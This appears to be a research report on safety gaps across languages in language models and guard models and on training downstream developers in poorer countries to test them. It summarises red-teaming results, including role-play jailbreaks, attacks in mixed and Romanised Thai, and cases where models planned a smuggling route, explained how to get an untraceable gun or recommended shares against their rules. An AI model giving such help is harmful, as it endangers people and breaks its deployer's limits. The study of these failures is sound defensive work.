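The strongest models have since mostly closed this safety gap between languages. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) reran MultiJail, an older test in ten languages, on 13 newer models. On average, the models gave unsafe answers 24.5 per cent of the time in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, and 22.2 per cent of the time in English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and several large open-weight models, including Kimi K2, were marginally safer in the first three languages than in the other four.

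However, the gap was 17.4 points for Llama 3.1-8B, 9.4 for EXAONE 3.5-7.8B (a small Korean model) and 8.8 for Mistral Large 3. Lee and colleagues mark only the Mistral gap as statistically significant, which is odd, because the other two gaps are larger and each model gave about 630 answers per language. The firm in Mombasa uses an eight-billion-parameter model, so it may well have a problem that larger models no longer have. A small model doesn't necessarily have a large gap, though, since Gemma-2-9B's was only 0.7 points.

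*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) found a similar split using prompts in four languages. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect safety scores in English and overall, while Llama 3 8B scored 0.61 in English and 0.53 overall. The overall figure includes English, so Llama 3 8B must have averaged about 0.50 in the other three languages.

A low rate of unsafe answers can also be misleading. A model that barely understands Swahili may fail to help with a harmful request because it can't help with any request in that language. A grader marked nearly a third of one small Llama model's Swahili replies as invalid.

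Switching language sometimes makes a model more cautious. In their main experiment, Lee and colleagues put 1,235 requests about weapons, political violence, crime and secret information to 14 models in English and Korean. The average harm score, on a scale of 0 to 100, was 10.2 points lower in Korean. But many of the requests used tricks such as role-play. When the team asked directly instead, as a clinic's patients mostly will, closed models were still slightly more cautious in Korean, but open models were less cautious in Korean than in English.

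*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) offers a partial explanation for why safety training works less well in languages with little data. Inside a model, a harmful request in such a language closely resembles a version adapted to local culture, but both connect only weakly to the patterns that English safety training produced. The evidence is correlational, but it fits earlier research cited by *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for West African languages. In that research, safety training cut harmful output by about 45 per cent in languages with plenty of data and by only 20 per cent in those with little. According to *LSR*, organisations in Nigeria and Ghana already use AI in health and legal services without safety tests in the languages their users speak.

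### Guards and graders in other languages

Guard models have larger gaps between languages than the best chat models. The multilingual version of *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) misses 4.6 per cent of harmful replies in English and 22.2 per cent in Hindi. It does nearly as well in Arabic and the European languages tested as in English, so developers working in those languages have much less to worry about than those working in Hindi.

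*SingGuard* (2026) reports that Meta's Llama Guard 3 caught 58 per cent of harmful prompts on one multilingual test and 29 per cent on another. On both tests, more than 95 per cent of the prompts it flagged were harmful. An engineer who reviewed only blocked prompts would therefore see few errors and overlook the harmful prompts that got through.

Training data in the right languages can fix much of this. *CultureGuard* (2025) compared two guards built on the same underlying model. The one trained on English averaged 64.2 across languages, and the one trained on multilingual data averaged 81.7. For *IndicGuard* (2026), a guard for English and ten Indian languages, average F1 on replies is only about one point lower in the Indian languages than in English. Developers should still be wary of long lists of supported languages. Qwen3Guard is reported to cover 119 languages, but *Harm Is Behavioural,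 Moderation Is Lexical* notes that data for such guards rely heavily on machine translation from English.

AI graders have the same weakness. Lee and colleagues compared panels of three AI graders with human judgements on 97 tasks. The panel that worked best on the original English prompts had a correlation of 0.88 with human judgements there, but only 0.73 on Korean translations. A panel that included two Korean models reached 0.84 on the translations. For Kazakh, *Qorǵau* (Goloburda, Laiyk and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o agreed with people on 90.4 per cent of verdicts, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only about 0.6.

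### What a translated test leaves out

*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of language from the effect of local knowledge. It tested guards and chat models on harmful and harmless texts from South-East Asia, each in English and a regional language. One part of the test covered general topics, and another covered requests for content about things people should not do in a particular country, such as breaking a religious taboo.

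On a 100-point measure of how well the models separate harmful texts from harmless ones, scores fell about 6 points when prompts were in a regional language instead of English. They fell about 36 points when local prompts replaced general ones, even when everything was in English. The models did well on prompts about local festivals and public figures when the intent was plain, but badly when judging the prompts required knowledge of what people in the country would find offensive or dangerous.

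The 36-point drop probably overstates the problem. This kind of score tends to fall when harmful items are rarer, and the team made them rarer in the local set by counting borderline prompts as safe. The models' loss of about 21 points on replies is more convincing, because there the team counted borderline cases as harmful, which should push the score up.

Lee and colleagues give examples of patchy local knowledge in models. Llama 4 Maverick refused to plan a smuggling route from Mexico to the United States but planned one from China to Korea. Claude Opus 4.5 explained how to get an untraceable gun in Dallas but refused the same request about Incheon, citing local law.

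So a downstream developer abroad has to create knowledge as well as receive it. For *ThaiSafetyBench*, Ukarapol, Chukamphaeng and colleagues (2026) translated about half of their 1,954 harmful prompts from an English set. For the rest, they drew on Thai slang, a government centre's list of false news stories, a guide to Thai manners and other sources. The prompts specific to Thailand consistently got more harmful answers than the general ones. For the clinic in Mombasa, equivalent prompts might ask about taking insulin while fasting for Ramadan, or use Sheng, the slang of Kenyan cities, to ask for pills.

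Local authors also have to decide what counts as harm, and outsiders may disagree with them. Ukarapol and colleagues count content that weakens reverence for the Thai monarchy as harmful, but withhold those 65 prompts from the public version to comply with Thai regulations. Tasawong and colleagues report that Thai law punishes insults to the royal family but not criticism, and their annotators could not agree on whether such criticism was safe. A foreign company that trains a model on a country's local test might teach it to avoid legitimate political argument.

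Qualified writers are also hard to find. Tasawong and colleagues hired 50 native speakers at $18 an hour but found nobody who met their requirements for Brunei, Laos, Cambodia or East Timor.

A low refusal rate does not necessarily mean that a model is unsafe, even when the test prompts were written in the local language rather than translated. *KZ-SafetyPrompts* (2026) contains 5,717 prompts written in Kazakh, of which GPT-4o refused 28.2 per cent. Goloburda and colleagues, using their own questions, judged 95.8 per cent of GPT-4o's Kazakh answers safe. Both figures can be right, because many safe answers aren't refusals. The prompts in *KZ-SafetyPrompts* imitate questions from teenagers and children, who often need a careful answer more than a refusal.

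### Four models built on other people's weights

Several regional organisations have retrained foreign open-weight models for their own languages. The table compares four well-documented cases.

| Model | Base | Builders | Notable training data | Safety result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION v4.8, 120B | Nemotron 3 (NVIDIA) | AI Singapore, with NVIDIA | Regional languages, reasoning and code; no safety set listed | Better than its base in five languages, worse in two |
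| Typhoon 2 and 2.1 | Mainly Llama (Meta) and Gemma (Google) | SCB 10X, Thailand | Prompts on sensitive Thai topics | No consistent change among regionally retrained models |
| Sherkala, 8B | Llama 3.1 | A university and company in Abu Dhabi, with Cerebras | About 100,000 safety examples | 87.1% safe in Kazakh |
| KazLLM, 8B and 70B | Llama | Nazarbayev University and Kazakh partners | Kazakh websites, news and online libraries | 74.8% (8B) and 88.1% (70B) safe in Kazakh |

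Kazakhstan offers the closest thing to a test of whether an experienced partner helps. Nazarbayev University began work on KazLLM in April 2024 with other institutions in Kazakhstan. According to Ramakrishnan, Mishra and colleagues (2025), foreign organisations built Sherkala, namely the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, the company Inception and the American chip maker Cerebras. Middle East AI News' *Inception & MBZUAI unveil Kazakh LLM* links Sherkala to an investment agreement between the governments of Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates.

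Goloburda and colleagues tested Sherkala, KazLLM and Meta's Llama models on 3,786 questions in Kazakh. Sherkala gave safe answers 87.1 per cent of the time, compared with 85.9 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 74.8 per cent for the small KazLLM. Sherkala's lead over Llama could be due to chance, but KazLLM's 11.1-point deficit is too large for that. In English, KazLLM trailed Llama by only 3.8 points, so a team that tested only in English would have missed most of the problem.

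The larger KazLLM scored 88.1 per cent, against 88.0 for Meta's 70-billion-parameter model, so the Kazakh team that built both KazLLM models could evidently retrain a model without making it less safe. This weakens the case that Sherkala's partners explain the gap between it and the smaller KazLLM. Perhaps the training harmed the larger model less, or the smaller one started from a version that had never been trained to refuse, as the Aegis model did. The comparison also isn't fully independent, because Preslav Nakov is an author of both Sherkala and the test.

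Thailand's results don't point to a simple explanation either. *Typhoon 2* (2024) describes a careful process in which the team listed topics that are sensitive in Thai society, generated examples, and added translated safety data to train a guard model. Yet when Ukarapol and colleagues compared Thai and South-East Asian models with the models they were built from, some were safer and some less safe. They suspect the quality of the training data made the difference, but they did not test this. Typhoon also had an advantage, because about a fifth of the test's prompts came from data Typhoon's developers had used for safety training.

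SEA-LION had a very experienced partner in NVIDIA, which *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) lists alongside AI Singapore. A much larger NVIDIA model acted as the teacher in the final stage of training. The 120-billion-parameter version's overall score on a regional benchmark rose from 49.3 to 63.4. Its safety score measures whether the model can recognise culturally inappropriate prompts and replies, not whether it refuses them. That score rose in Tamil from 0, which is no better than guessing, to 65.6, but fell in Indonesian from 55.2 to 49.3. The smaller version still scored 0 in Tamil and Burmese.

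An experienced partner therefore doesn't reliably protect a model's safety, and a local team can protect it without one. Sherkala's safety examples could explain its result just as well as its partners' skill could. To tell which mattered, researchers would have to give the same examples to a team working without partners.

### Where developers outside America lead

Developers outside the United States sometimes build better guards than American companies do. Among existing guards, Alibaba's was the best at judging replies about South-East Asian culture, ahead of Meta's and Google's. A regional team then did slightly better with guards trained on about 870,000 artificial examples per language (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2026, *SEA-Guard*). On local prompts in regional languages, the team's largest guard scored 61.7, compared with 59.4 for Google's 27-billion-parameter guard, 47.6 for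 Alibaba's eight-billion-parameter guard and 32.4 for Llama Guard 4. The team's guard did about as well on the same prompts in English, scoring 59.7.

The same researchers helped to build both the guard and the test, so an outside check would be useful. Alibaba's guard did slightly better than theirs on general replies. Adding general safety data would probably have improved their guard's results on those replies, but in early experiments it made the guard worse on local content. The artificial data also needed human checking. Native speakers reviewed 3,200 examples and rated about 8 per cent as poor in both writing and labelling. Most of these poor examples were in Burmese.

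Regional knowledge can help a model even without safety training. When Tasawong and colleagues added a one-sentence instruction to consider a country's norms, an earlier SEA-LION model's score on local prompts in regional languages rose by 7.3 points, while Llama 3.3's score fell by 2.7 and GPT-4o's by 1.5. The instruction helped only the model that already had regional knowledge, which is consistent with Cohen and Levinthal's argument that firms need related knowledge to make use of new information.

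South Korea's AI Safety Institute co-wrote *ROK-FORTRESS* with the American company Scale AI, and Korean policy experts set its severity scale. The small classifier that Ukarapol and colleagues released for grading Thai answers cheaply is a less convincing example. It was 84.4 per cent accurate, but 79.5 per cent of the answers in its dataset were safe, so labelling every answer safe would have been nearly as accurate.

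### Computing power, people and networks

An essay on Africa from Brookings, an American think tank, cites a survey of data scientists on Zindi, an African platform. Only 1 per cent had graphics processors on site and 4 per cent paid for them online. The other 95 per cent used ordinary laptops or free services with tight limits. Sub-Saharan African countries also have an average of 87 power cuts a year.

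The firm in Mombasa can train its adapter for a few dollars, so computing power is not its main obstacle. Retraining a large model for a whole region costs far more. The hardware and training times listed in *SEA-LION-v4.8* imply that its two models took roughly 13,000 processor-hours, or about $53,000 at an assumed $4 an hour, not counting failed attempts. Paying the 41 contributors for a month would probably cost several times as much.

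Losing one person can undo a small firm's learning. Suppose an engineer in Mombasa spends 40 days learning to design safety tests, and each year has a one in four chance of leaving for a better salary. The chance of the engineer staying three years is about 42 per cent. If the engineer left, the firm would keep the scripts but lose the person who knew when to distrust the grader. The engineer could leave without emigrating, by working remotely for a foreign employer.

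People who move abroad can also bring skills back. Panuthep Tasawong, of the Thai institute VISTEC, worked on *SEA-SafeguardBench* as a visiting scholar at AI Singapore. Eight native speakers of Kazakh and Russian, all postgraduates at English-speaking institutions, translated the questions for *Qorǵau*, which was developed mostly at a university in Abu Dhabi. Developers in Kazakhstan can download *Qorǵau* for free, but they can't as easily ask why a question is worded as it is unless they know someone who worked on it.

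Developers in much of Africa find it harder to make contacts among safety researchers. Brookings reports that cost and strict visa rules risk shutting African developers out of the networks where these researchers share knowledge. Developers can get a written guide online in seconds, but advice on an odd test result usually comes from someone who has seen one before. Training programmes try to create these contacts.

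### Does openness equalise safety?

Supporters of open models argue that open models let poorer countries take part in safety work. As Brookings describes the argument, outsiders can examine a model, fine-tune it to be safer and help decide what counts as acceptable behaviour. The regional projects support this, since SEA-LION, Typhoon, Sherkala, KazLLM and SEA-Guard all started from another developer's weights.

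The essay itself is more pessimistic, concluding that African developers remain dependent on companies that choose what to share. It quotes Sienka Dounia, an African safety researcher who has met scepticism when asking for access to models. This objection is weaker for open-weight models, because anyone can download published weights without asking, whereas the essay also counts staged releases and paid online access as open. Developers still depend on the company for the next version and for anything it hasn't published, such as its safety data.

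The lack of money is a stronger objection. Under an open licence, the firm in Mombasa has the same rights as Airbnb and the same responsibility for what its model tells people, but far less money to meet that responsibility. Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025), in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, reply that safety spending is an investment, because people adopt technology they trust. They point to M-PESA, Kenya's mobile-money service, whose security reassured its users. They also argue that imported technology works best when its safety measures fit local risks. Their argument is plausible, but a clinic may never learn that its help line gave a bad answer, whereas a payment service quickly loses customers when money disappears.

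On balance, open weights have widened participation, but mainly among institutions that already had money. Singapore's National Research Foundation paid for SEA-LION, and Sherkala's builders had one of the world's most powerful AI supercomputers. The firm in Mombasa is more likely to benefit indirectly, from tests and safeguards that a regional institution makes and gives away.

Some of these would be cheap. *MultiJail* already has 315 general prompts in Swahili. If writing and checking each new prompt took 20 minutes, 600 prompts about Kenyan health care would take 200 hours and cost $3,600 at the rate Tasawong and colleagues paid. Every developer of a Swahili health product could then use them. A single firm has little reason to pay for this, since its competitors could use the same prompts for free, but a ministry, a university or an upstream developer could easily afford it.

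## What past technology transfers achieved

A funder of a set of Swahili test prompts also has to decide whether to pay someone to teach developers how to use it. Governments and aid agencies have faced similar choices in other industries for decades, such as whether to send a machine or an instructor, and whether to give each firm its own consultant. Economists have measured some of the results, in a few cases with randomised experiments. These experiments are better evidence than the questionnaires and patent counts behind much of absorptive-capacity theory.

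### Machines with and without training

Until recently, a study of post-war Italy seemed to offer the cleanest comparison between transferring equipment and transferring know-how. *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers* (Giorcelli, 2019) examined a Marshall Plan-era American aid programme that took Italian managers to US firms and gave Italian companies advanced machines. According to the paper, an unexpected budget cut confined the programme to five provinces, so applicants elsewhere could serve as a comparison group. It reported that firms that sent managers performed better for at least fifteen years, while the gains from new machines levelled off, and that each kind of help made the other more valuable.

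The *American Economic Review* retracted the paper on 1 December 2026, so it is no longer reliable evidence. In a comment with the same title, Cantoni (2026) reported finding no evidence that the programme was limited to five provinces and no trace of the records on participating firms. The programme existed, but it sent about 360 people to America, not 1,275, according to Il Post's *C'è un grosso caso di frode nel mondo accademico* (2026). One of the five provinces, Monza, did not become a province until 2004.

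Giorcelli sent the journal images of documents said to date from the 1950s. A font specialist hired by the journal found modern digital text in nine of the ten, as Crosnoe (2026) reports in *Economics journal retracts UCLA professor’s article, citing evidence authenticity issues*. Giorcelli contests the retraction.

The retraction removes a piece of evidence that other researchers had cited hundreds of times, so any review that relied on it needs rechecking. But the retraction does not show that machines work just as well without training.

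Giorcelli and Li (2026) reach a similar conclusion about China in *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development*. They followed steel plants for more than four decades after the Soviet Union helped to build them in the 1950s. Some plants received only Soviet machinery, while others also received training for their engineers and production supervisors. The comparison relies on chance delays in finishing the projects and on the unexpected end of the Sino-Soviet alliance, which left some plants without the promised instructors.

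Giorcelli and Li report that the advantage from machinery faded where no training came with it. Training had lasting effects on plants' performance, helped them upgrade their technology while China's economy was closed, and later increased their exports to the West. Productivity also rose at related establishments nearby in the supply chain.

The retraction notice concerns only the Italian paper, in which Li had no part. But Il Post reports that other economists have since raised doubts online about more of Giorcelli's work, and that Giorcelli has not yet answered them. The steel study also depends on data the authors assembled themselves, so it would be wise to wait for an independent check of the records. Even if the data are sound, the plants that missed out on training may have performed poorly partly because they opened late, just as China entered the upheaval of the Great Leap Forward.

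No trustworthy long-run study supports the claim that tools must come with teaching. The better evidence on teaching comes from experiments in which researchers randomly chose who got help.

### Consultants in Indian mills

*Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that gave large textile firms in India free consulting. The consultants taught 38 routine practices, such as recording defects, finding out why looms had stopped and tracking stock. Fourteen plants received a month of diagnosis, then four months of help putting the advice into practice. Six control plants received only the diagnosis.

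The experiment therefore compares telling a firm what is wrong with helping it to change. Plants that received the full treatment raised their use of the 38 practices by about 38 percentage points, while plants that received only the diagnosis raised it by about 12. A developer who receives a critical test report or downloads a good guide is in much the same position as the diagnosis-only plants.

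Productivity at the treated plants rose by 17 per cent in the first year. According to the Innovation Growth Lab, which catalogues trials of business policy, quality defects fell by about a third and stocks by a sixth. The researchers estimated that profit rose by about $325,000 a year per plant. The project paid a reduced rate of $75,000 per plant for the consulting, which would have cost a firm around $250,000 at the full rate. Even at the full rate, a plant would have recovered the cost in about nine months.

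Bloom and colleagues found that many owners had never heard of these practices or did not appreciate their value, and concluded that lack of information was the main barrier to adopting them. Competition did not force owners to adopt them, because badly managed mills could survive. This is encouraging for efforts to spread know-how by teaching, though the size of the effect is uncertain because the study covered only twenty plants.

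Four of the researchers went back in 2017. In *Do Management Interventions Last?* (2020), Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues report that the treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but still used many more than the control plants. If the losses were steady, they came to roughly 8 per cent a year. The most common explanations were that a manager had left or that the directors had no time. Practices had spread to other plants owned by the same firm, but hardly at all to other firms.

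Half the practices surviving after eight or nine years is an impressive result for five months of consulting. But a weaving mill runs the same looms for years, while a software firm that replaces its base model twice a year has many more occasions to skip a test and never resume it. Mills also learn of defects when buyers return the cloth, whereas a software firm can easily miss that its model has stopped refusing harmful requests.

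### One consultant for several firms

Five months of consulting for every downstream developer would be too expensive, so the cost of teaching matters as much as its effect. In *Improving Management with Individual and Group-Based Consulting*, Iacovone, Maloney and McKenzie (2022) compared individual consulting with consulting in small groups at 159 Colombian makers of car parts. They assigned a third of the firms to each method and a third to a control group. The group method was based on agricultural extension, in which an adviser works with several farmers together, and cost about a third as much per firm as individual consulting.

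Individual and group consulting both improved firms' management practices by about 8 to 10 percentage points. A budget that pays for consulting 50 firms individually could have helped about 150 in groups. Over the next three years, employment grew significantly in the firms taught in groups. The effects of individual consulting on firms' results were smaller and could have been due to chance.

The experiment supports the conclusion that group consulting is much better value than individual consulting, but not that it teaches better. With about 53 firms in each arm, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit from individual consulting. Lane and Lubatkin's theory suggests that groups may do comparably well because firms that make similar things with similar staff should learn readily from one another, but the experiment did not isolate the cause.

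Developers may find it harder to learn by sharing their problems with each other. A car-parts maker risks little by describing a messy storeroom to its neighbours, but a start-up that shows competitors the prompts that break its product gives them something they could use.

### Workers with a reason to refuse

Verhoogen (2017) argues that firms can fail to learn even when the gains are large, and that economists' earlier view of learning was too simple. They used to think that firms learned more or less automatically by producing things, so a country that acquired a steel or car industry would acquire the know-how too. An experiment in Sialkot, a Pakistani city that makes footballs, is an example of learning failing despite large gains.

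In *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (2017), Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues describe a die they invented to cut soccer-ball panels with less wasted artificial leather. It lowered costs by only about 1 per cent, but profit margins in the industry averaged about 8 per cent, so nearly every firm stood to gain. The team gave the die and instructions to 35 firms. After fifteen months, only five had used it to any real extent.

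Factory owners paid their cutters by the piece. The new die slowed the cutters down at first, and none of the money saved on material went to them. Some protected their earnings by telling the owners that the die did not work well.

The researchers then ran a second experiment among the firms that had received the die. In some of these firms, they offered one cutter and one printer about a month's wages for showing the owner that they knew how to use the die. Adoption rose significantly. The payment was tiny compared with what the firm could save, but the owners had not thought of offering it, partly because they did not know that their workers were misleading them.

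The Sialkot result can be reconciled with Szulanski's finding that motivation mattered far less than absorptive capacity, because Szulanski rated the motivation of whole units. In Sialkot, the owner had good reason to adopt the die, but the worker using it had none. A survey of owners alone would probably have recorded lack of knowledge as the barrier to adoption.

A similar conflict could arise in a five-person software firm. The engineer who writes 600 test prompts may get blamed for delaying a release that someone else promised by a certain date. Paying for the engineer's time, or letting the engineer decide when the product is ready, might help more than another tutorial. The analogy is imperfect because the football firm gained from the die and its owner only had to share that gain, while a safety test may bring in no money to share.

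### Short courses

Most training programmes are much shorter than five months. *Small business training to improve management practices in developing countries* (McKenzie, 2021) pooled estimates from randomised trials of business courses and found that training raised sales and profits by 5 to 10 per cent on average. Many of the early trials had found no significant effect on either, and policymakers had begun to conclude that training doesn't work.

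The individual trials were mostly too small to detect an effect of that size. Suppose profits vary between firms so widely that their standard deviation equals the average. With the usual 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power, the number of firms needed in each group is:

n = 2 × 7.84 ÷ d²

Here d is the effect as a share of average profit. Detecting a 10 per cent gain requires about 1,570 firms in each group, and detecting a 5 per cent gain requires about 6,270. Measuring profits several times reduces these numbers, but a trial with 200 firms would still usually miss gains of this size. Similarly, a pilot course in safety evaluation could appear to fail when it had helped a little, or appear very successful because a few participants were lucky.

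McKenzie also identifies ways to make courses more effective, including mentoring by people who know the local market and teaching simple rules of thumb. Rules of thumb suit safety work fairly well, because a developer can remember a crude rule such as "Test before and after every fine-tune, with at least 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts."

A gain of 5 to 10 per cent is worthwhile for a cheap course that helps a shopkeeper keep better accounts, because small improvements add up. Partial improvements are less useful in safety evaluation, where a team that learns to run prompts but never checks its grader may gain little and end up trusting a wrong score.

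### Know-how sold with a licence

Firms can also buy know-how from its owner, but the contracts are hard to write well. Suppose an Indian manufacturer licenses a foreign chemical process and pays half the fee in advance and half after the foreign company's engineers have trained its staff. Once the staff are trained, the manufacturer could refuse the second payment, because the foreign company can't take back what it taught. If the manufacturer pays everything in advance, the foreign company has little reason to teach well.

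Arora (1996) explains in *Contracting for tacit knowledge* how a patent can solve the problem. The foreign company can withdraw permission to use the patented process, without which the know-how is worth much less. The manufacturer therefore has reason to make the second payment, and the foreign company has reason to teach because it expects the money. Indian licensing agreements fit this account, since they tended to bundle technical services, such as training and help with quality control, with patent rights. But the pattern could also arise if complicated technologies simply involve both more patents and more training.

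An upstream developer that has published a model's weights under a permissive licence lacks this leverage, because it has nothing to withdraw and no fee to collect. It could still bundle teaching with things it controls, such as hosting, technical support or early access to its next model, but this would mostly reach customers who already pay.

### Training for safety

Business studies measure gains that firms want for themselves, but three other kinds of programme taught people to prevent harm. The closest to this case is a set of workshops for software developers. Weir, Becker and Blair (2023, *Incorporating software security*) ran them with 88 developers in eight organisations, without relying on security specialists. The developers listed threats to their own products and worked out how to persuade product managers to pay for the fixes.

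The workshops helped teams identify security problems and get them into their planned work. They seemed to help most where the developers had known little about security. This runs somewhat against the prediction that experienced teams gain most from outside knowledge, although beginners also have more room to improve. Participants needed very little guidance to think of threats, but they had lacked a way to make the case for addressing them to the person who controlled their time.

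This evidence is weaker than a trial would provide, because there was no control group, the results come largely from interviews and recorded discussions, and nobody measured whether the finished software had fewer flaws. Ordinary software security is also easier to teach than model safety in one respect, because many software flaws have known fixes that last, whereas further fine-tuning can undo a repair to a model.

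Workplace safety has a much larger literature. *Relative Effectiveness of Worker Safety and Health Training Methods* (Burke, Sarpy and colleagues, 2006) combined 95 studies with about 21,000 participants. Workers learned more from practising a task and discussing it than from lectures, pamphlets or videos, and had fewer accidents and illnesses afterwards. Most of these studies did not assign workers at random, so employers who chose hands-on training may have been more careful in other ways.

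*A systematic review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety training* (Robson, Stephenson and colleagues, 2012) included only randomised trials, 22 in total. It found strong evidence that training changes how workers behave, but not enough evidence to tell whether it reduces injuries or illness.

It is hard to measure whether training prevents injuries, partly because injuries are rare. If 3 in 100 workers have an injury each year and training prevents a fifth of those injuries, a trial needs about 11,400 workers in each group to detect the difference reliably. Serious harm from a help line would be rarer still, and harder to notice. A programme for downstream developers will therefore have to be judged mainly on what the developers do and how their models score, which leaves some doubt about how much harm it prevents.

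The analogy also fails because the engineers in Mombasa would be protecting patients they never meet. Roofers who learn to fasten a harness protect themselves, and their employers may save on compensation and lost time.

After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, Western governments paid to make Soviet-designed reactors in eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union safer. They provided equipment, simulators on which operators could practise, and support for national regulators. In 1989, plant operators set up a worldwide association whose members inspect one another's plants. The donor governments paid largely because radiation crosses borders and an accident could harm their own people. This suggests that people at risk from open-weight models might fund safety engineering training for downstream developers, even when the developers gain little from it.

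Nobody knows how many accidents this assistance prevented, because there is no comparison group and serious accidents were already rare. Donors also worried that improvements would keep the most dangerous reactors running longer. Lithuania, Bulgaria and Slovakia eventually agreed to close their oldest reactors to join the European Union, so much of the reduction in risk came from political pressure rather than teaching. There were also only about sixty such reactors, all in known locations, whereas model derivatives are far more numerous and nobody knows where all of them are.

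### When other people get the benefit

The mills in India failed to adopt practices that would have paid for themselves within a year. Downstream developers similarly lack information about safety practices, which often bring no profit, so a programme modelled on the one in the mills would probably achieve less.

Suppose the six-day safety check costs the firm in Mombasa $1,200 and prevents $6,000 worth of harm to patients, of which the firm would bear 5 per cent, or $300, through complaints and a lost contract. The check is worth doing for the public, but it costs the firm more than it saves. Training that halved the time needed would lower the cost to $600, but the firm would still have no financial reason to carry out the check because it would save only $300.

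The firm would start to gain only if it bore a fifth of the harm, or a tenth with training. Training therefore halves the pressure that a customer or regulator would have to apply. But training alone would not change what the firm does in this example, so an evaluator who looked only at what firms did afterwards would judge the course a failure.

Developers also have motives other than money. Those in the security workshops apparently needed little persuading that security mattered, and many engineers would be horrified to learn that their help line had given a parent the wrong dosage for a child. Where people already care, a lack of know-how may well be the main obstacle. A programme ought to find out whether a team cares about safety before choosing between teaching it and paying it.

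### Six criteria for judging a programme

The criteria below follow from these studies. The first and third probably matter most, because a team cannot do the work without having practised it and will stop if the work leaves it worse off. The last two concern the evaluation, since a programme could do well on the first four without anyone being able to prove it.

| Criterion | Evidence behind it | Question for a programme |
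|---|---|---|
| Supervised practice | In India, plants that had months of help changed about three times as much as plants that had only a diagnosis (Bloom and colleagues) | Do participants test their own product with an experienced person at hand? |
| Cost per team that changes | In Colombia, groups improved as much as single firms for a third of the cost (Iacovone and colleagues) | What does it cost to get one more team to adopt a practice, and would groups be cheaper? |
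| A reason to use the skill | In Pakistan, a month's wages for key workers raised the use of a die that firms had left idle (Atkin and colleagues) | Does the person who does the extra work gain or lose by it? |
| Durability | Indian plants had dropped half of the new practices by 2017, often after a manager left (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues) | Does the team still do the work two years later, with different staff and a different model? |
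| A fair measure of the effect | Most trials of business courses were too small to detect a gain of 5 to 10 per cent (McKenzie) | Is there a comparison group, and are there enough teams to detect a realistic change in what they do? |
| Records that outsiders can check | The Italian firms' records could not be found when another economist looked for them (Cantoni) | Can someone independent confirm who took part and repeat the analysis? |

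## Capacity-building programmes assessed

Governments, companies and UN bodies run programmes that promise to build skills in AI safety. Participants might attack a large developer's model, take an online course, attend a three-day workshop or have a specialist test their own product. The firm in Mombasa does not know how safe its help line is, so help with testing it would be the most useful. Singapore runs the best-documented programme that offers this.

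### Singapore's assurance pilot

In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), began matching organisations that put AI products into use (deployers) with companies that test them, in the Global AI Assurance Pilot. The pilot involved 17 deployers and 16 testers (AI Verify Foundation, *Assurance Pilot Main Report*, 2025). About half were based in Singapore and the rest in eight other places, including Taiwan, Britain and the United States. The deployers included banks, a hospital, an airport operator and software companies. All but one of the products were live, though seven were in a trial version or open only to selected users.

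Each pair decided which risks to test, how to measure them, what inputs to use and how to judge the answers. Deployers worried most about inaccurate answers, followed by harmful content and breaches of their industry's rules. Many pairs spent a total of 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks. Deciding what to test took up much of that time, so most testers ran only a few hundred cases. A test of that size can reveal a serious fault, but would usually miss a rise in harmful compliance from 2 to 5 per cent.

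Most of the lessons concern judgement. Thirteen of the 17 pairs had trouble finding or creating suitable test data, and they rarely used standard benchmarks except to check public-facing products for harmful content. Martin Saerbeck, of the testing company Aiquris, said that "running some tests and computing some numbers, that is the easy part". He found it harder to know which tests to run and how to interpret the results.

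Changi General Hospital's product, which summarises medical reports, is a good example. A standard quality score might weight every fact in a report equally, but a wrong polyp count from a colonoscopy could make the whole summary useless. The tester, SoftServe, therefore added a check of the facts the model had extracted and ran them through the decision tree in the medical guidelines to see whether they led to the right recommendation. Engineers could then tell whether the model had misread the report or drawn the wrong conclusion from it. The clinic's help line could use a similar check on children's doses.

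Even specialists make mistakes with the statistics. In a guest article in the pilot's report, Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI writes that catching a failure that occurs 0.01 per cent of the time, with 99.99 per cent confidence, takes about 10,000 prompts. The number of prompts, n, has to satisfy:

(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ = 0.0001

This gives about 92,000. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing at least one such failure is only 63 per cent. A beginner could easily copy the wrong figure, so a programme that teaches testing needs someone to check its calculations.

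### Who did the testing

The pilot required an outside company to carry out the tests. Deployers therefore worked with experts on their own products, which is more than most courses offer, but they did not necessarily practise testing. The same rule applies in the pilot's permanent successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which AI Verify Foundation launched on 7 July 2025. Four detailed case studies from the two schemes show how much the deployer's role can vary.

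AI Verify Foundation's *Assure.ai Customer Service Chatbot* (2025) reports that Fourtitude, which builds customer-service chatbots for Malaysian utilities and public bodies, wrote 68 test prompts itself, covering cultural, racial and religious matters and general safety. Writing these was some of the hardest work. The tester, AIDX, applied ten methods of attack to each prompt, producing 680 further tests. If results for the same prompt are modestly correlated, these tests give perhaps as much information as 360 independent prompts would. AIDX also ran the tests on Claude, the closed model underneath the chatbot, to see what Fourtitude's safeguards added. A developer who has fine-tuned an open-weight model needs the same kind of comparison.

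KBTG, the technology arm of a large Thai bank, took a smaller part in designing the tests for its staff assistant. AI Verify Foundation's *Jingjai* explains that the bank did not have to supply data or review the test cases. The tester, Vulcan, spent about two weeks running 1,276 attacks in Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai written in Roman letters. KBTG assigned two people for about four weeks. When asked in Thai, the assistant named shares to buy, although it was supposed to give only factual information. Attacks in Romanised Thai succeeded less often, but only because the assistant did not understand them well. KBTG learned a lot about its product, but probably less about how to design the next test.

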